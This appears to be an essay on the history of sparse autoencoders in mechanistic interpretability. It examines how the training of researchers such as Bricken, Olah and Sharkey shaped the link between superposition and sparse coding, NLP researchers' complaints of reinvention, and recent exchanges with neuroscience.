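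Bricken says that his agenda and the team's seemed to be "running in parallel in research tastes". The team was already interested in sparsity when it hired him, so his having studied it sounds more like a reason for hiring him than an influence on the team's research. He also says that plenty of ideas were in circulation when he joined the group of five, and that his main contribution was to test them quickly and carefully.

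His training helped the team more obviously with the older literature. He had pointed out related work that the toy-model team missed. He also knew Olshausen, who later commented on the 2023 study, although Olah's group had been in touch with Olshausen since at least 2020.

In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what might be happening inside a model if features were the wrong unit of analysis. Bricken found this hard to answer because, he said, he now thought "so much in terms of this feature space". He could still name results that would count against the framework. The features might only be clusters in the data, or the representations might form a continuous surface instead of discrete points. The later experiments on random networks and curved features tested much the same possibilities.

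### Olah and the toy-model team

Chris Olah, by contrast, has no undergraduate degree. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he describes applying for a Thiel Fellowship and says the adults in his life accepted his plans once he had $100,000 to pursue them. Sholto Douglas, a Google researcher who took part in the interview with Bricken, recalls Jeff Dean saying he hired Olah after a cold email, and adds that Olah had no formal background in machine learning.

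Yet Olah's early framing resembles a physiologist's. The 2020 essay is about what individual neurons respond to and how they connect. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he wrote that he didn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience". That shouldn't be taken too literally, since by then he had presented at the Redwood Center and discussed tuning curves with Brian Wandell. But the essay's opening point also suggests why someone without his contacts might start with single neurons. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many stimuli as they like, which no physiologist can do in a brain.

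Software also influenced the framing. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that Olah compared neural networks to computer programs in 2015. A 2021 paper from his group then defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem for anyone who hopes to read a network like code, because a neuron with five unrelated meanings is like a variable whose meaning changes from line to line.

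*Toy Models of Superposition* is harder to match to anyone's training, because a large team that consults outside experts can use ideas that none of its members studied. Its use of the physics term "phase change" is poor evidence of a physicist's influence, since Donoho and Tanner had already written about phase transitions in sparse recovery. The paper's bound comes from compressed sensing, and its acknowledgements include specialists from that field.

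### Sharkey and the recovery of known components

Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, has a Cambridge degree in pre-clinical medicine and neuroscience, according to The Org's *Lee Sharkey*. His CV (Sharkey, 2021) describes a course project at ETH Zürich in which he modelled the hierarchy of the visual cortex to predict video frames.

His master's dissertation at Glasgow may be more relevant. He used artificial cancer-genome data to test how well two algorithms could separate mutational signatures, the patterns of damage that different processes leave in the genome. One was non-negative matrix factorisation. Conjecture's 2022 post has a similar design. Its autoencoder also allows only non-negative strengths, and the researchers again tested on artificial data whether an algorithm could recover the ingredients.

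The post treats interpretability as a recovery problem throughout. One of its checks for real activations assumes that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right. This is an informal version of identifiability, and it would come naturally to someone who had written a dissertation on separating mixed signals.

The resemblance doesn't establish that the dissertation inspired the post. Beren Millidge and Dan Braun co-wrote the post, and artificial data with known components are a standard test. Bricken also commented on the post around the time of his stay in Berkeley. The acknowledgement doesn't include his suggestions, but it shows that the Conjecture team had a link to the sparse coding community while writing.

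Sharkey has changed his method but kept the language of neuroscience. *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes his work as "digital neuroscience". It also says problems with sparse dictionary learning led his team to develop parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

### Groups that began with sparse coding

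Zeyu Yun's 2021 study of BERT shows the clearest match between the researchers' background and their method. Yun's co-authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who had helped develop fast encoders for sparse codes a decade earlier. Their expertise explains how they knew what to do, but it didn't determine every choice, since they used an iterative solver instead of that kind of encoder.

Demba Ba connects Bricken to a group that works on sparse recovery. He sat on Bricken's thesis committee and co-wrote *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which brought matching pursuit into the autoencoder. David Klindt's group starts from a different theory, about when the variables underlying a dataset can be identified. Both groups treat the one-pass encoder as a limitation that a better algorithm might overcome.

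Bricken and his co-authors at Anthropic had worried about the opposite problem, that a better algorithm might find features the network can't use. The two groups disagreed because someone studying recovery wants to find the variables that generated the data, whereas Anthropic's team wanted to find the ones the model uses. Training in sparse coding doesn't explain the disagreement, since Bricken had that training too.

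The researchers' workplaces influenced the framing, as did their education. Anthropic's researchers used a method from language-model training to plan the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Hoagy Cunningham, who had worked on small models in Sharkey's project, joined this much larger study after he moved to Anthropic.

### How far training explains the ideas

The relevant papers were public, and getting from superposition to sparse coding takes little specialist knowledge. The Conjecture post makes the argument in a few lines. If a network has more features than dimensions, methods that find at most one direction per dimension can't find them all. If only a few features are active at once, sparsity can help separate them. Sparse coding was already the name for using sparsity to find an overcomplete set of directions, so a literature search would have led to it.

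Others had also combined the same parts without starting from superposition. Subramanian and his co-workers, for example, trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017 because they wanted interpretable representations of words. Sharkey himself thought his post had advanced the field only a little, which also counts against his training having played a decisive role.

Later histories can make the development look more direct than it was. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents a case study in which exploring superposition "led to the development of sparse autoencoders" for transformers. This describes Conjecture's motives fairly, but it leaves out the autoencoders for word vectors and the dictionary for BERT, which both came before the toy models.

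Some accounts also describe earlier work imprecisely. Heap and colleagues write that superposition in visual data, under another name, is a founding observation of computational neuroscience. That is true of images as weighted sums of patterns, but it doesn't mean neuroscientists had already proposed that a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* repeats the claim that Yun's earlier dictionary for transformers was "non-overcomplete", which conflicts with the description in Yun's paper. If that description is correct, the claim is an error that makes the later work look more original.

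Even people close to events simplify them. Bricken said in the interview that Olshausen "basically invented sparse coding back in 1997", but Olshausen and Field published their model in 1996, and Földiák's network for learning sparse codes dates from 1990. Such slips are harmless in conversation, but they are a reason to prefer documents from the time, such as Bricken's CV, to recollections.

### The complaint about reinvention

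The best-documented complaint about forgotten earlier work comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied the same models with little contact. NLP researchers had published analyses of the internals of neural language models by 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its approach was new, and turned to language models in 2021.

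Many interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Concern about the risks of AI often drew them in. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Popular guides to the field often began their reviews of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look further back.

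Saphra and Wiegreffe collect the resulting complaints from social media. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Tim Davidson described watching interpretability researchers rediscover curved geometric structures that others had already studied.

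Saphra and Wiegreffe make a milder point about sparse autoencoders, which none of these three comments addresses. They say that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse codes, and cite Subramanian's work among their examples. They also regard the autoencoder as a form of probing without labels, and argue that it shares many of probing's problems.

One of those problems also affects the evidence for sparse autoencoders. Studies from 2018 and 2019 had shown that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues later found a similar weakness in automatic interpretability scores for autoencoders. Researchers who knew the probing literature would have had reason to compare trained networks with random ones from the start. Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using shuffled weights, so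 the precaution was already known in interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves offer much of the defence, calling the split a historical accident and saying that many NLP researchers didn't know about the forum posts. Some people concerned about AI risk argued against publishing, because the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities. The newcomers also brought attention and money to interpretability. Some of their findings, such as how pairs of attention heads cooperate to continue a repeated sequence, went beyond the earlier work. Neel Nanda conceded in a 2023 panel discussion that his community's efforts to publish at academic conferences hadn't extended to specialist NLP venues.

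The complaint fits some sparse autoencoder papers better than others. Bricken and colleagues cite the word-vector papers, whereas Conjecture's post cites the older mathematics and neuroscience but not those papers. Sharkey had studied neuroscience and used matrix factorisation, so the post's citations roughly fit his education. Training may have affected which predecessors people recognised more than which method they chose.

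### Back to neuroscience

Neuroscientists have also begun to borrow from interpretability. *Trading places*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, reports that neuroscientists responded enthusiastically to the 2020 essay's call to study individual neurons and weights. The article compares the project to connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons in a brain.

Olah got a cooler reception when he appealed to neuroscientists directly. In 2026 he gave a keynote by video at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference held that year in Lisbon. At his request the organisers didn't post the talk online, but an attendee describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to this account, Olah told the audience that they could help explain language models and that there were "two to three years" in which to influence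 the effects of AI.

The attendee, a neuroscientist, reconstructs two reasons behind the appeal. The first is that brains and language models both have neurons, so some of the same tools should work on both. The second is that language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them, they probably won't understand the brain either. Olah made much the same comparison in his 2021 essay, but used it to explain the advantages of his own job.

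The attendee broadly accepted both points but thought that Olah had misjudged the audience. Neuroscience used to attract people who wanted to study intelligence in general as well as people who wanted to understand brains. Many of those interested in intelligence have since moved to AI, so the audience was largely people who had chosen to stay. They applauded a hostile question. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that two fields with shared methods can still have different goals.

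In his thesis, Bricken argues that the conditions that favour superposition in AI models probably also exist in the brain, where neuroscientists have long discussed the idea as "population coding". He expected sparse autoencoders to work on brain data and mentioned new collaborations to try this. Population coding isn't equivalent to superposition, though, because many neurons can jointly represent something even when there are fewer features than neurons.

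*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes an early attempt to apply sparse autoencoders to models of brain activity. The researchers started with a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. Such recordings have no equivalent of words, so it is hard to tell what the transformer has learned from them. The researchers inserted a TopK autoencoder into the transformer to split its representations into separate, interpretable features.

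Sparse coding also began with the visual cortex, where the sparse code was the activity of the neurons. In the mouse study, cortical activity is instead the transformer's input, and the autoencoder finds a sparse code for the transformer's internal activations. The features it finds may reveal patterns in the recordings, but they can't show whether the mouse's neurons use superposition. To test that, researchers would have to look for an overcomplete set of features in the recorded activity itself, then check whether other parts of the brain respond to them.
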